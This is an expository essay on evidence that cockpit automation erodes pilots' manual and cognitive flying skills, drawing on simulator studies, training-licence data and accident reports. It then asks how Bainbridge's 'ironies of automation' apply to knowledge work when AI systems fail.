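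Pilots suspected that automation was eroding their manual skill long before anyone measured a loss. *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners* (Ebbatson, 2009) describes a 1985 survey by Curry of pilots who had recently moved from older aircraft to the Boeing 767. More than 80% strongly agreed that the new technology could erode manual skill, but only 63% believed that their own skills had suffered. Those who saw no decline in themselves may have been overconfident, or they may have kept their skills, since 87% of the pilots surveyed were trying to fly by hand as much as possible. A 2007 review by Owen and Funk collected 31 pieces of evidence that automation erodes flying skill, but almost all of them were pilots' opinions.

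### What the automation takes over

Several systems share the work in a modern airliner:

- The autopilot moves the flight controls.
- The autothrottle adjusts the engines' thrust.
- The flight director works out which control inputs the aircraft needs and displays them, so that a pilot can follow them by hand.
- The flight management computer stores the route, calculates distances, times and fuel, tracks the aircraft's position and resets the navigation equipment at each point along the way.

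Another system monitors for failures and alerts the crew. A pilot who switches off only the autopilot moves the controls himself, but the flight director still shows him how to move them. In raw-data flying, he also switches off the flight director and flies using the basic instruments.

### The 747 experiment

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 volunteers who flew the Boeing 747-400 for US airlines. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying, 73% of it in aircraft with a flight management computer. All 16 had received considerable training in raw-data flying, but only two still practised it at least sometimes.

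Each pilot spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport most of them did not know. The copilot worked for the researchers and did what the pilot asked, but offered no advice and pointed out no problems. The pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach, in which the crew breaks off the landing and climbs away. The researchers counted a speed error when a pilot strayed more than 10 knots from the assigned speed, an altitude error when he strayed more than 300 feet, and a course error when the needle showing his distance from the course reached the end of its scale.

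The table adds up the speed, altitude and course errors. In both columns the pilots flew by hand along a route stored in the flight management computer.

| Phase of flight | Errors with the flight director on | Errors in raw-data flying |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 16 of 144 (11%) | 13 of 144 (9%) |
| Approach | 0 of 128 (0%) | 6 of 128 (5%) |
| Missed approach | 3 of 64 (5%) | 15 of 64 (23%) |

With the autopilot flying the arrival, there were five errors in 144. Arrivals flown by hand with the flight director on were worse than one might expect, mostly because of speed errors. Casner and colleagues suspected that pilots had trouble with the autothrottle, or did not fully understand it, when they used it without the autopilot.

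They concluded that the pilots' ability to scan the instruments and control the aircraft was mostly intact, with some rustiness. That is fair for the approach but generous for the missed approach, where pilots flying on raw data missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds. (According to one sentence in the article, the error rate was higher with the flight director, but the article's own table shows the reverse.) Some of the other errors were also large. The seven speed errors on the raw-data arrival averaged 42 knots.

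The pilots did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer. They used radio beacons on the ground instead, which meant following their progress closely and resetting the equipment at each point. All of them had trained in this, but none still practised it. Only one of the 16 completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a navigation error.

The pilots lost track of the flight, though nearly all of them could still operate the radio equipment. Four failed to descend to an altitude they had read aloud from the chart. Four did not set the final approach course printed on the chart, and three descended below the published minimum altitude. Seven misjudged the point at which to break off the landing, and six flew the wrong heading afterwards. Casner and colleagues thought that pilots were failing to check the chart periodically, work out where they were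 and decide what to do next.

The researchers also secretly disabled the alerts that normally warn the crew of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. They first made the pilot's altimeter lag, then skewed his heading indicator, while other instruments in the cockpit still read correctly. Finally, they blocked the system that senses air pressure, which made every airspeed reading wrong.

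| Number of pilots, out of 16, who | Faulty altimeter | Faulty heading indicator | False airspeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| said that something was wrong | 16 | 15 | 16 |
| checked other instruments | 11 | 10 | 15 |
| diagnosed the problem | 13 | 9 | 15 |
| left the assigned altitude or heading, or came close to a stall | 12 | 6 | 15 |

Almost everyone noticed each failure, but many still drifted off altitude or flew too slowly. With the faulty altimeter, 11 of the 16 pilots checked another altimeter, but seven of them still drifted more than 300 feet from their altitude, as did all five who didn't check. With the false airspeed, 15 pilots flew slowly enough to set off the stick shaker, a device that shakes the control column when the wing is about to stall. Fourteen of the 16 lowered the nose at the first warning, as they should have, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots set off the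 shaker at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

Seven pilots said their airline's regular training at least sometimes included puzzling instrument readings, but they handled the failures no better than the other pilots. Casner and colleagues suggested that this training might cover only a few familiar failures.

### Mind-wandering

An experimenter asked the pilots roughly every two minutes whether they were thinking about the task, the flight in general or something unrelated. Their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time when the automation was flying, compared with 7% in raw-data flying. This is awkward for designers, because one purpose of cockpit automation is to give pilots more time to think ahead. Werfelman (2015), in *Use It or Lose It*, mentions a companion study of the same sessions, which found that during uneventful periods pilots' minds sometimes wandered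 instead of planning ahead.

Pilots whose minds wandered more also made more navigation errors. The correlation was 0.56, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the two rise together in a perfectly straight line. Squaring it shows that about 30% of the variation in one measure goes with variation in the other. Mind-wandering over the whole session correlated more strongly with the number of stick-shaker warnings, at 0.76. Mind-wandering had no significant relationship with errors in hand-flying.

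Casner and colleagues propose that some pilots follow the flight closely while the computer navigates, and so keep practising in their heads, whereas others let their attention drift and gradually lose the skill. If so, a supervisor could maintain a cognitive skill just by supervising actively. But the correlations do not establish this. A pilot who was tired or bored that day might have let his mind wander and made more errors without having lost any skill. The sample is also very small. Standard 95% confidence intervals would run from about 0.09 to 0.83 for the first correlation and from 0.42 to 0.91 for the second, so the true relationship with navigation errors could be strong or close to zero.

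### Do hand skills last longer than cognitive ones?

The result repeats an older one by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971), who tested people's instrument flying after four months without practice. Casner and colleagues describe the results in terms of hand-eye and cognitive skills. Hand-eye skills, which cover scanning the instruments and moving the controls, survived the break surprisingly well if people had learned them thoroughly. Cognitive skills deteriorated significantly, including recalling the steps of a procedure, keeping track of which remain, picturing where the aircraft is, doing mental arithmetic and recognising that something is abnormal.

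Although automation had done much of the work, the 747 pilots had flown an average of 623 hours in the previous year, so it is striking that the same pattern appeared. This experiment alone can't show that hand-eye skills are naturally more durable, because the pilots had practised the two kinds of skill unequally. Eleven of the 16 at least sometimes flew by hand with the flight director on, whereas none practised navigating by radio beacon, which may explain some of the difference. Mengelkoch and colleagues stopped all practice, so their experiment is better evidence that the kind of skill matters.

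The gap in the 747 experiment also depends on how one counts. A crude total gives 34 errors in 336 assignments (10%) for the raw-data results and 27 in 160 (17%) for navigation. But the navigation errors were often more serious. Pilots who missed an altitude were off by an average of 4,686 feet in the navigation test, compared with 732 feet in the raw-data arrival.

The researchers also didn't know how well these pilots had flown 20 years earlier, or how pilots with less automated careers would have done in the same simulator. They measured how well 16 volunteers performed in 2014 or shortly before, and inferred a loss of skill because the pilots had once trained in these tasks. That inference is reasonable for basic navigation, which the pilots must once have been able to do, but weaker for the false airspeed, which some of them might have struggled with at any point in their careers.

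Reviews from outside aviation give mixed evidence on how well manual skills last. Ebbatson cites a 1998 review by Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, who found that complex, mainly cognitive skills are likely to fade faster than simple physical ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) pooled 1,344 results from 457 reports on procedural skills with a physical component. People who stopped using such a skill lost half of their training gains in accuracy after about six and a half months, and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. Using the hands is evidently not enough to keep a skill from fading. Airline pilots may keep their handling skills longer than these averages suggest, because they learned them thoroughly and most still fly by hand during part of each flight.

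### Studies that found weaker hand-flying

Other findings on handling are less reassuring. In 1995, Veillette compared pilots of two versions of the same basic jet, one with electromechanical instruments and little automation, and the other with electronic displays and extensive automation. In a simulator, pilots of the more automated version followed their course and approach significantly less accurately on several measures.

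Unlike the 747 experiment, this one had a comparison group, but Ebbatson lists several weaknesses. Veillette did not collect detailed histories of the pilots, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The pilots of the automated version also varied considerably among themselves. And he scored them by root mean square error, which is a blunt measure:

root mean square error = √(average of the squared deviations from the assigned path)

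If one pilot flies steadily 50 feet too high and another swings smoothly between 70 feet too high and 70 feet too low, both score about 50, though the second is having much more trouble controlling the aircraft. Ebbatson therefore also analysed how pilots moved the controls, including how rapidly they made corrections, and found differences that measures of the flight path alone had missed.

For *Impact of Glass Cockpit Experience on Manual Flight Skills*, Young, Fanjoy and Suckow (2006) had an instructor rate 110 professional pilots in a training device with old-fashioned round dials. They expected pilots with more hours in glass cockpits (flight decks with computer-generated displays) to fly worse. In the abstract, they report that pilots who are more likely to use automated modes scan their instruments less effectively and have weaker manual skills.

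The results give little support to the idea that pilots lose skill when automation flies. Hours in glass cockpits did not predict a poorer instrument scan or less accurate flying. Pilots with more of these hours tended to know instrument procedures better (a correlation of 0.29), and the researchers thought this might be because modern navigation displays help pilots to visualise an approach. Pilots who flew more approaches by hand were somewhat smoother on the controls (a correlation of 0.24). Both relationships are weak, each accounting for less than a tenth of the variation between pilots. The first also conflicts with the idea that automation erodes all cognitive skill, although knowing a procedure isn't the same as keeping track of it in flight.

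Pilots did worst in the study reported in Gillen's *Diminishing Skills?* (2010). He had 30 airline pilots fly five manoeuvres in a simulator during their regular training, without a briefing beforehand. They had no autothrottle, flight director or map. A check pilot graded them from 1 to 5, where 4 met the standard for an American airline transport licence and 3 was the level of a basic instrument pilot. The average grade was below 4 on every manoeuvre, ranging from 3.2 on take-off to less than 2.4 on holding, in which a pilot flies a racetrack-shaped pattern while waiting for permission to continue.

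Gillen noted that pilots often use raw data on take-off but hardly ever for holding, so practice could explain the difference. It could also be that cognitive skills fade faster, since a pilot in a holding pattern has to keep working out where he is, and the results can't distinguish between these explanations.

Gillen's pilots nonetheless all agreed that they could fly a take-off, an engine failure, an instrument approach and a missed approach using only raw data, 53% strongly and 47% somewhat. Yet 79% also thought that their basic instrument skills had declined over time. Their answers were unrelated to their grades, which Gillen took as a sign of false confidence.

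Differences in method help explain why Gillen's pilots did worse than those Casner and colleagues tested. Gillen graded his pilots against a licensing standard, whereas Casner and colleagues let their 747 pilots be 300 feet off before counting an error. Gillen also took away both the map and the flight director, so his pilots had to navigate and handle the aircraft at the same time. In the 747 experiment, pilots flying on raw data still had a route from the flight management computer.

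### Recent practice and long experience

Ebbatson's main study tested airline pilots on a demanding manual task that included an instrument approach and a missed approach. An examiner judged that a significant proportion flew poorly. The amount of recent hand flying significantly affected pilots' performance, especially their airspeed control, but longer-term manual experience did not. Ebbatson, Harris and colleagues published this work in a journal in 2010. The full title of *Flying the Needles* (2016), a study of 126 randomly selected airline pilots, likewise attributes a loss of fine-motor flying skill to automation.

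If thousands of hours of past manual flying do little to help a pilot who hasn't practised lately, Bainbridge's first generation of supervisors may have less of an advantage over the next generation than she assumed. But all of these pilots had learned to fly by hand, so the study gives little evidence of what that first training is worth compared with none. It also measured how they flew on the day, not how fast an out-of-practice pilot would recover.

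Recent practice may not be the whole cause. Pilots who fly well may choose to fly by hand more often, and those who have lost confidence may avoid it. Ebbatson worried about a spiral in which a lack of practice reduces confidence, which leads to even less practice.

Casner and colleagues found no significant link between recent practice and hand-flying errors during the arrival and approach. This is weak evidence against Ebbatson's findings, because only two of Casner's pilots practised raw-data flying, and a comparison with so few could easily miss a real effect.

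Nobody seems to have repeated the 747 experiment since. Leonidov (2025), in *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, still relies on it for the claim that cognitive skills fade faster than handling in modern cockpits. He also wrongly credits it with finding that cognitive skills declined by about 30% over four months without practice. The four-month figure comes from Mengelkoch and colleagues, and the only 30% in the 747 article is the share of variation in navigation errors associated with mind-wandering.

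The mistake matters in practice because Leonidov used the figure to model how often pilots should train. His model assumes that skill declines exponentially and that pilots should not fall below 80% of their original level. If they lost 30% in four months, they would reach that limit after about two and a half months. Training that often might still be sensible, but the experiment provides no evidence that skill declines at that rate.

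### Skills with no manual component

The difference between handling and thinking matters for office work because the skills that automation might displace there are almost entirely cognitive. When the computer fails, an accountant who has spent years approving its figures needs to remember how they fit together, know what should happen next and notice when one of them is wrong. The 747 pilots had the most trouble with similar tasks, so the good news about their handling is little reassurance about the accountant's skills.

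The pilots are only loosely comparable to accountants, because they had to keep up with a moving aircraft, while an accountant can usually stop and look something up. But many of the pilots' navigation errors happened when the right answer was on a chart in front of them, which they knew how to read but no longer checked often enough. A desk worker who is used to a computer keeping track of the work could make the same mistake.

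All of this evidence comes from people who had learned the work properly. The average 747 pilot had flown roughly 4,800 hours without a flight management computer, if his hours followed the percentages above. Casner and colleagues recommended some extra practice in raw-data flying, but stressed that this assumes pilots master the skills first. They warned that their findings might no longer hold if pilot training changed, particularly if it put less emphasis on basic handling or instrument scanning.

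## Are pilots trained for automated cockpits less skilled than their predecessors?

Airlines provide the closest existing test of the generational prediction. Cockpits became much more automated during the 1980s and 1990s, and pilots trained before and after that change have since worked at the same airlines. So far, the later pilots seem to fly by hand about as well as the earlier ones, and how often pilots have flown recently seems to matter more than when they trained. But all of them learned to fly by hand, which limits what the comparison can show.

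### Captains and first officers

*A Flight Simulator Study to Evaluate Manual Flying Skills of Airline Pilots* (Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues, 2014) tested two very different groups of pilots from a major European airline. The captains flew long-haul routes in the Airbus A340, and the first officers (co-pilots) flew short-haul routes in the smaller A320.

| | Long-haul captains | Short-haul first officers |
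|---|---|---|
| Number of pilots | 27 | 30 |
| Average age | 50.4 | 30.4 |
| Average years since flight school | 24.6 | 4.5 |
| Average flight hours in total | 15,020 | 3,374 |
| Average landings in the past 30 days | 3.4 | 16.6 |
| Broke a limit on the approach | 7 (25.9%) | 2 (6.7%) |

The captains had probably left flight school in the late 1980s and the first officers in the late 2000s. The researchers picked pilots at random and the airline put the test on their work schedules, because pilots who volunteer for such experiments tend to be fairly skilled. Only two pilots were volunteers, and they replaced captains who had called in sick.

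Each pilot flew into Munich in a simulator at the end of a night shift. After a missed approach, the autopilot and flight director stopped working, and the pilot had to land using raw data. Two radio beams showed him the centre line of the runway and the correct angle of descent. To meet the licensing standard, he had to stay within one dot of each beam on the instrument's scale.

The failures alone are weak evidence of a difference, because there were only nine. If captains and first officers were equally likely to exceed a limit, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time. The size of the deviations is stronger evidence, because the captains' root mean square error was more than twice the first officers', both laterally and vertically.

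If pilots trained in a more automated era were worse at flying by hand, the first officers should have done worse than the captains. Haslbeck and colleagues expected the captains to do worse, because they flew fewer landings and had been out of flight school longer. The researchers concluded that long-haul work erodes manual skill.

Other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. The captains were 20 years older. Their aircraft was more than four times as heavy and so slower to change its path, although the researchers point out that Airbus designs the two cockpits to be very similar and that both aircraft respond to the controls at comparable rates. The first officers may also have done better partly because they had reportedly practised flying by hand in their last two simulator sessions, whereas the captains had mostly practised making decisions in theirs.

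### Recent practice or generation

Comparing long-haul captains with short-haul first officers cannot separate the effect of recent practice from that of generation, because the captains had both older training and fewer landings. For *Flying the Needles*, Haslbeck and Hörmann also included short-haul captains and long-haul first officers, and had all 126 pilots in the four groups fly a raw-data approach.

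| | Short-haul | Long-haul |
|---|---|---|
| First officers | Trained more recently, fly many landings | Trained more recently, fly few landings |
| Captains | Trained longer ago, fly many landings | Trained longer ago, fly few landings |

Haslbeck and Hörmann found that a pilot's fleet, short-haul or long-haul, was the strongest predictor of performance, with long-haul pilots flying less accurately. This suggests that recent practice matters more than a pilot's generation, since a generational effect would appear mainly as a difference between captains and first officers. Recent practice also predicted performance significantly better than time since flight school, total flight hours or hours on the same type of aircraft.

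This agrees with Ebbatson's earlier finding that recent hand flying mattered but long-term manual experience did not. Recent flying may also matter more than long experience when pilots make decisions. *Pilot experience and performance in an airline environment* (Todd and Thomas, 2013) describes an experiment by Wiggins and Bollwerk on how private and other non-airline pilots make choices in flight. The pilots' hours in the previous 90 days were a better predictor than their total hours or licence of whether they chose the best option.

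These results don't rule out an effect of generation, because time since flight school combines that effect with forgetting. A captain who trained 25 years ago learned on less automated aircraft, which should help him if Bainbridge was right, but he has also had 25 years to forget what he learned. If the two effects are about equally large, time since flight school will predict very little even though both are real.

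A test at a single date cannot separate the effect of time since flight school from the effect of when pilots trained, because pilots with the same number of years since flight school also trained in the same year. Researchers would have to repeat the test, for example with pilots five years out of flight school in 2010 and again with pilots five years out in 2030. Both groups would have had the same time to forget, so lower scores in 2030 would be better evidence for the generational prediction, provided that the two groups had flown equally often in the months before the test.

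The recency result is still somewhat bad news for airlines. Young first officers on long-haul routes may land only a few times a month, and their more recent training does not seem to protect their skills.

### The multi-crew pilot licence

Some airline pilots have also trained with less flying in real aircraft since November 2006, when the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets aviation standards, introduced the multi-crew pilot licence. It takes students with no flying experience to the co-pilot's seat of an advanced airliner (Baldwin, *Pilot Project*, 2013).

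On the traditional route, a student earns a commercial licence by building up hours, largely in light aircraft, and learns to work in an airline crew afterwards. Students on the newer route train in a crew from early on, mostly in simulators. They start in light aircraft and finish on the airliner they will fly for their employer, usually an Airbus A320. Instructors are supposed to judge them by what they can do, although programmes still plan a set number of hours. Students must also make real take-offs and landings in the airliner, normally at least 12.

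ICAO's first data on the results came from 586 trainees in 15 programmes. *Bright Prospects* (Rosenkrans, 2014) reports that they averaged about 286 hours of training, of which only about 85 were in real aircraft. The other 70% or so took place in simulators. All but one of the schools that reported had a 100% pass rate, and the other had a 98% pass rate. Some airline captains had worried about flying with the graduates but came to prefer them to traditionally trained co-pilots.

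These figures are less impressive than they look. Mitchell Fox, who presented them for ICAO, acknowledged that nobody had collected data on how many students dropped out, and a school can reach a 100% pass rate by removing its weakest students before the final test. ICAO also had no data on how graduates performed as captains, and because it had created the licence, it had an interest in the licence's success.

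The data did show that some graduates had trouble with precision approaches and normal landings during their first flights with passengers. Fox was surprised that they also had trouble monitoring the flight's progress during cruise, which is the supervisory part of the job. Most of these problems led only to a discussion with the instructor, and about 1% led to a failed manoeuvre. Graduates needed an average of 105 flights before the airline fully qualified them, but one needed 281.

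Careful selection may explain much of their success. Sponsoring airlines helped choose the students in all 15 programmes, and Lufthansa accepted only about 9% of its applicants (Rosenkrans, 2014, *Timely Refinements*). Dirk Kröger, who worked for Lufthansa's training company, said that if an airline had already built competency-based methods into its traditional course, students from either route turned out the same by the end of line training. If he was right, selection and teaching matter more than the licence.

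Some pilots thought the data left out something important about flying alone. Tanja Harter, an A320 captain who spoke for the international pilots' federation, argued that students learn from the emotion of being responsible for their own lives, and that a simulator cannot reproduce it. Responding to similar worries, Fox said ICAO had never intended to abolish solo flying. Harter also wanted airlines to follow graduates through their everyday flights until they became captains, and perhaps beyond.

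Wikander and Dahlström reviewed the literature and interviewed people in the industry for *The Multi Crew Pilot Licence*, about seven years after the licence began. They found no sign of significant shortcomings compared with traditional training. However, they doubted that any school had really managed to train by competence rather than hours, so they were judging a method that schools had only partly adopted. The review started as a bachelor's thesis at Lund University's flight school, which itself offered the licence. They disclosed this and acknowledged that they had little data.

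### Flight data from 374 first officers

*A Quantitative Analysis of the Impact of Traditional vs. MPL* (Balkan, Soran and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to what Harter asked for. It compares 123 first officers who held the multi-crew licence with 251 who had trained traditionally, using recordings from everyday flights in a single airline fleet between January 2024 and March 2025.

Airlines routinely scan flight recordings for exceedances, moments when an aircraft goes outside a preset limit. Balkan and colleagues calculated exceedances per 1,000 flights for 17 kinds of event and seven measures of manual flying. Holders of the multi-crew licence had significantly fewer hard landings (p = 0.008) and significantly fewer touchdowns too far along the runway (p < 0.001). They also did better on stall warnings and fuel imbalance, though fuel imbalance has little to do with handling the aircraft.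 Balkan and colleagues concluded that the data did not support claims that the licence harms manual skill.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. With 24 comparisons, about one would fall below p = 0.05 on average even if the two groups were identical. A strict correction would require p below about 0.002, and only the result for long touchdowns clearly meets that standard. The researchers used Fisher's exact test, which assumes that every flight is independent. If a handful of poor pilots caused most of the hard landings, the p-values understate the uncertainty.

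The groups may also have differed in ways unrelated to training. In their abstract, Balkan and colleagues mention no adjustment for how long the pilots had been flying, how strictly the airline had selected them, which airports they used or which captains they flew with. Captains usually fly about half the landings, and cautious captains may take the difficult ones or correct a co-pilot's mistake before it causes a hard landing.

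Even so, this is fairly good evidence against a large loss of ordinary landing skill. Pilots usually land by hand, so a serious weakness in the graduates should have been visible over 15 months. The data are weaker evidence of how well the graduates take over when something fails, because everyday flights rarely include an unexpected failure. A co-pilot who lands smoothly with working instruments might still cope badly without them.

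### Cadets with a few hundred hours

Australian research gives a better idea of how much earlier flying experience matters. Todd and Thomas used examiners' grades from three airlines to compare cadets, who had trained specifically for an airline and had few other hours, with "direct entry" pilots, who had flown elsewhere first. None of them held a multi-crew licence, but the cadets, like graduates of multi-crew licence training, had flown little.

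At one airline, cadets joined with an average of 246 flight hours and direct entrants with 3,826, most of them from outside airline flying. Examiners tested both groups in a simulator around the time they joined. Everyone met the required standard, so the comparison is between how many in each group exceeded it.

| Exceeded the standard | Cadets | Direct entrants |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument approach | 69% | 91% |
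| Normal landing | 73% | 88% |
| Engine failure in cruise | 74% | 88% |
| Situation awareness | 76% | 88% |

The cadets were also behind on three of the other 13 measures. At a second airline, where examiners tested pilots five years after they joined, the difference had nearly disappeared. Cadets did somewhat worse at working with the crew, but not significantly worse at handling the aircraft or on any of the required manoeuvres.

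This suggests that cadets start behind and catch up, although Todd and Thomas did not follow the same people over time. The five-year comparison included only 35 cadets, and their scores still tended to be a little lower. Other results from the second airline indicate that flying hours matter early on. In a larger group of pilots there, only 16% of those with fewer than 1,500 hours exceeded the standard for handling, compared with 69% of those with more. The low-hour group contained only 19 pilots, all former cadets.

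Cadets can catch up only if the job gives them practice. In an earlier study, Todd and Thomas found that first officers with fewer than 1,500 hours left the autopilot on until a significantly lower altitude than their more experienced colleagues did. There was no significant difference in technical performance between the two groups, but the less experienced pilots were choosing to fly less by hand, although they needed the practice most.

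### Students who learned on screens

Many student pilots now take their first lessons in aircraft with electronic displays, without learning to read the old-fashioned dials that some of them later have to use. Reading dials is only a small part of manual flying, but researchers can use it to study never-skilling directly.

Flight instructors at one American college reported that 95% of students who had trained on screens had trouble keeping track of the situation when they moved to dials (Whitehurst and Rantz, 2011, *Digital Training to Analog Flying*). About a third struggled only slightly at the start, and 7% were still struggling at the end of that phase of training. The 5% who had no trouble had all used dials before. The students who struggled lacked the skill at first, but most of them acquired it during the course.

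Whitehurst and Rantz then tried to measure the effect in *Transitioning from Digital to Analog Instrumentation* (2011). Six students flew four simulated flights with a digital display. Three then flew four more with dials, while the others stayed with the digital display. The students who switched flew less accurately, both in cruise and on the approach.

The p-values of 0.04 and 0.002 are misleading because Whitehurst and Rantz analysed the 24 later flights as though 24 different people had flown them. Flights by the same student tend to resemble each other, so one weak student in the dial group could account for much of the result. Whitehurst and Rantz called their work a pilot study and asked for a larger one.

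A larger experiment with complete beginners did not find the same problem. Wright and O'Hare taught 62 psychology students the basics of flying, gave them three training flights in a simulator with either an electronic display or dials, and then tested them on the same display or the other one. The display they had trained on made no significant difference to how accurately they flew in the test. Students tested on the electronic display did worse than those tested on dials, even though students preferred the electronic display. Three flights may be too few to form habits that are hard to change, which would explain why these beginners switched more easily than the college students.

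Pilots who never learn to read dials may not need to, since most will spend their careers in front of screens. They may also be better at reading those screens than their predecessors. In *Now you see it, now you don't* (2018), first officers spotted changes on flight displays faster and more accurately than captains did. The researchers had expected the reverse, and suggested that the result might be among the first signs of a generation trained on electronic displays. Another possible explanation is that the first officers were younger, since reaction times slow with age.

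### Air France 447 and Asiana 214

People who worry about pilots' manual skills often cite two accidents. On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked its airspeed probes. The autopilot disconnected, and a co-pilot pulled the nose up. Occupational Health & Safety's *AF447 Report Triggers Alarm Bells* (2011) recounts that the Airbus A330 climbed from 35,000 to 38,000 feet and then fell at 10,000 feet a minute. At one point the stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds. All 228 people on board died.

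The French investigators, the BEA (2012), found that the crew never connected the loss of airspeed readings with the procedure for it. The monitoring pilot noticed late that the aircraft was leaving its path. Neither pilot recognised the stall, so they did not make the inputs that could have ended it. They had not been trained to fly by hand at high altitude or to use the airspeed procedure there. The BEA also thought the shock of the disconnection helped explain the excessive control inputs, according to FlightGlobal.

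This looks more like never-skilling than deskilling, but only for a narrow task. The co-pilots could fly by hand, but they had not learned to do it in the thin air at 35,000 feet, where the autopilot normally flies and an aircraft needs more delicate handling. An older pilot who had also left high-altitude flying to the autopilot would have lacked the same practice, so their generation does not explain the gap. Todd and Thomas note that the crew had many flight hours, so more hours of the usual kind might not have helped.

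In the second accident, in July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 came in too low and too slow at San Francisco and hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the crew had mismanaged a visual approach in the Boeing 777. The pilot flying had unintentionally switched off the automatic airspeed control, and the crew did not monitor the speed adequately and broke off the landing too late. The pilot flying had thousands of hours on other aircraft but was still training on the 777. The Board criticised his preparation for visual approaches and how the manufacturer and the airline had explained the automation. The crash therefore involved poor understanding of the automation as well as weak manual flying.

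Two accidents cannot show that pilots are getting worse, because they leave out the crews who took over from the automation and landed safely. According to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*, European regulators had analysed other cases of blocked airspeed probes before the crash. A fair assessment would include how the crews in those cases coped. Finding a trend would require the share of takeovers that went wrong in each decade.

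Major US airline accidents became rarer after 1983, according to Strauch's figures, but this doesn't show whether pilots' manual skill got better or worse, because engines, warning systems and air traffic control improved too. Comparisons between aircraft can also be hard to interpret. Halldale's *Glass From The Beginning* reports that from 2002 to 2008, single-engine light aircraft with electronic displays had a lower overall accident rate than those with dials, but a higher fatal accident rate. Owners may have taken the better-equipped aircraft on longer flights in worse weather.

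### Less manual practice, but never none

Every airline pilot has flown by hand in training. Even the holders of the multi-crew licence averaged about 85 hours in real aircraft and also flew simulators by hand. Researchers who compare them with traditionally trained pilots are testing the effect of less manual practice, but Bainbridge's prediction concerns operators who may have had none.

The difference could be very large, because people usually learn fastest at the beginning. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that skill grows with hours of manual practice according to this formula:

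skill = 1 − e^(−hours / 40)

| Hours of manual practice | 0 | 20 | 85 | 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skill, as a share of the maximum | 0% | 39% | 88% | 99.8% |

On this curve, a pilot with 85 hours is only 12 percentage points behind one with 250, and a small study might easily miss that difference. A pilot with no hours is 88 points behind the one with 85. An airline could cut manual training by two thirds and see little change in its pilots, then wrongly conclude that it could drop the rest. This fits Casner and colleagues' warning about changes to basic training.

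The real curve may have a different shape, and nobody can measure its lower end on working airline pilots. Measuring it would require co-pilots who had watched an autopilot for years but never flown by hand, and no regulator would license them.

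## Does knowledge work have a manual fallback?

A pilot whose autopilot disconnects has to fly the aircraft at once, but a lawyer whose AI system produces a bad contract can usually write another one tomorrow. Most knowledge work can wait like this, which removes much of the urgency from Bainbridge's argument. But besides time, the employer needs enough people who can do the work by hand.

### Which failures require a takeover

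Bainbridge thought the right response to a failure depends on how easily the process can stop and how fast it goes wrong. Where shut-down is simple and cheap, the machinery should do it automatically. For other processes, the time available matters:

- If the process will tolerate several minutes without attention, the operator can work out what is happening and then shut it down by hand.
- If there is less time, the operator may be able to buy some with responses he has practised until they are automatic. This takes frequent practice on a realistic simulator, and the training has to cover every kind of failure. If there are more actions than he has time for, the machinery must do some of them.
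- If the failure takes only seconds and comes without warning, as it can in some nuclear reactors, only a reliable automatic response will do, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she held that nobody should build the process.

These distinctions lead to four questions about any job that AI has taken over. The answers below are for typical cases and might not apply to a particular contract or patient.

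| | Contract draft | Court filing due tonight | Failed software service | Deteriorating patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the situation get worse while the person thinks? | No | Only because the deadline gets closer | Yes, customers can't use the service | Yes, sometimes within minutes |
| What does stopping cost? | A delay | Possibly the client's case, unless the court allows more time | The service has already stopped, and losses grow until it is back | Staff can stop using the AI, but not stop treating the patient |
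| Can a person do the work by hand in time? | Yes, if they can draft | Only if someone who knows the case is free | Restoring an earlier version may take minutes, rewriting the faulty part weeks | Yes, if a trained clinician is nearby |
| Can people do it at the volume the automation reached? | A few contracts, but not thousands | One filing, but not dozens in one night | No, people can't answer thousands of requests a second | One patient, but perhaps not every ward at once |

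Only the patient and the software service are much like a plant or an aircraft. Rewriting a bad contract isn't a takeover in the strict sense, because nothing is running while the lawyer works. The court filing is in between, because the document doesn't change but the lawyer runs out of time. Other people set this deadline and can sometimes extend it, unlike the physical limits in a plant.

The same profession can include tasks that can wait when an automated system fails and tasks that can't. A radiologist whose AI system fails can often leave a routine scan until the next day, but not the scan of a patient who may be having a stroke.

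Knowledge workers can also gain time in roughly the way Bainbridge described. An engineer can restore the last working version of the software, and a lawyer can ask the court for an extension. These steps are much easier than writing the program or the filing, so an employer could teach them even to staff who have never done the full job by hand. But someone still has to find the fault or write the filing later.

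### Redoing, repairing and refusing the work

When an AI system produces unusable output, people can redo the work, repair the output or reject it. During an outage, they can only do the work themselves, wait or switch to another system.

Redoing the work takes the full manual skill. A lawyer who redrafts a contract from scratch needs to know which clauses it should contain, how to word them and what the client wanted. This fallback is the slowest, but it protects best against a bad draft because the new one need not reuse any of it.

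Repairing the output usually takes less writing than starting from scratch, but the person has to find the fault and fix it without breaking something else. In a long contract, a new definition on page 2 can change the meaning of a clause on page 40. Someone who could write a simple contract from scratch might not be able to repair a complicated one they didn't write.

In *AI and the ironies of automation*, a blog essay that applies Bainbridge's paper to AI agents, Friedrichsen suggests that repair could become a separate occupation. "AI fixers" would keep doing by hand the work that AI normally does, and companies would call them in when an AI system failed and could not correct its own error. He writes that the first ones have already appeared but gives no numbers.

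This would give a small group the practice that everyone else has lost. But a fixer who arrives after the failure knows little about the particular case. In Bainbridge's terms, he has the skill and long-term knowledge but needs time to build working storage. Somebody also has to pay him to do work by hand that a machine does more cheaply, even in years when nothing goes wrong.

A person can refuse the output without being able to produce anything better, but they need enough judgement to see that it is unacceptable and enough authority to turn it down. Refusal works as a fallback only if the organisation can do without the output or has something else to use. A company that refuses a new version of its accounting software can keep the old one, but a hospital that refuses a diagnosis still has a patient who needs one.

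### The case that knowledge work can pause

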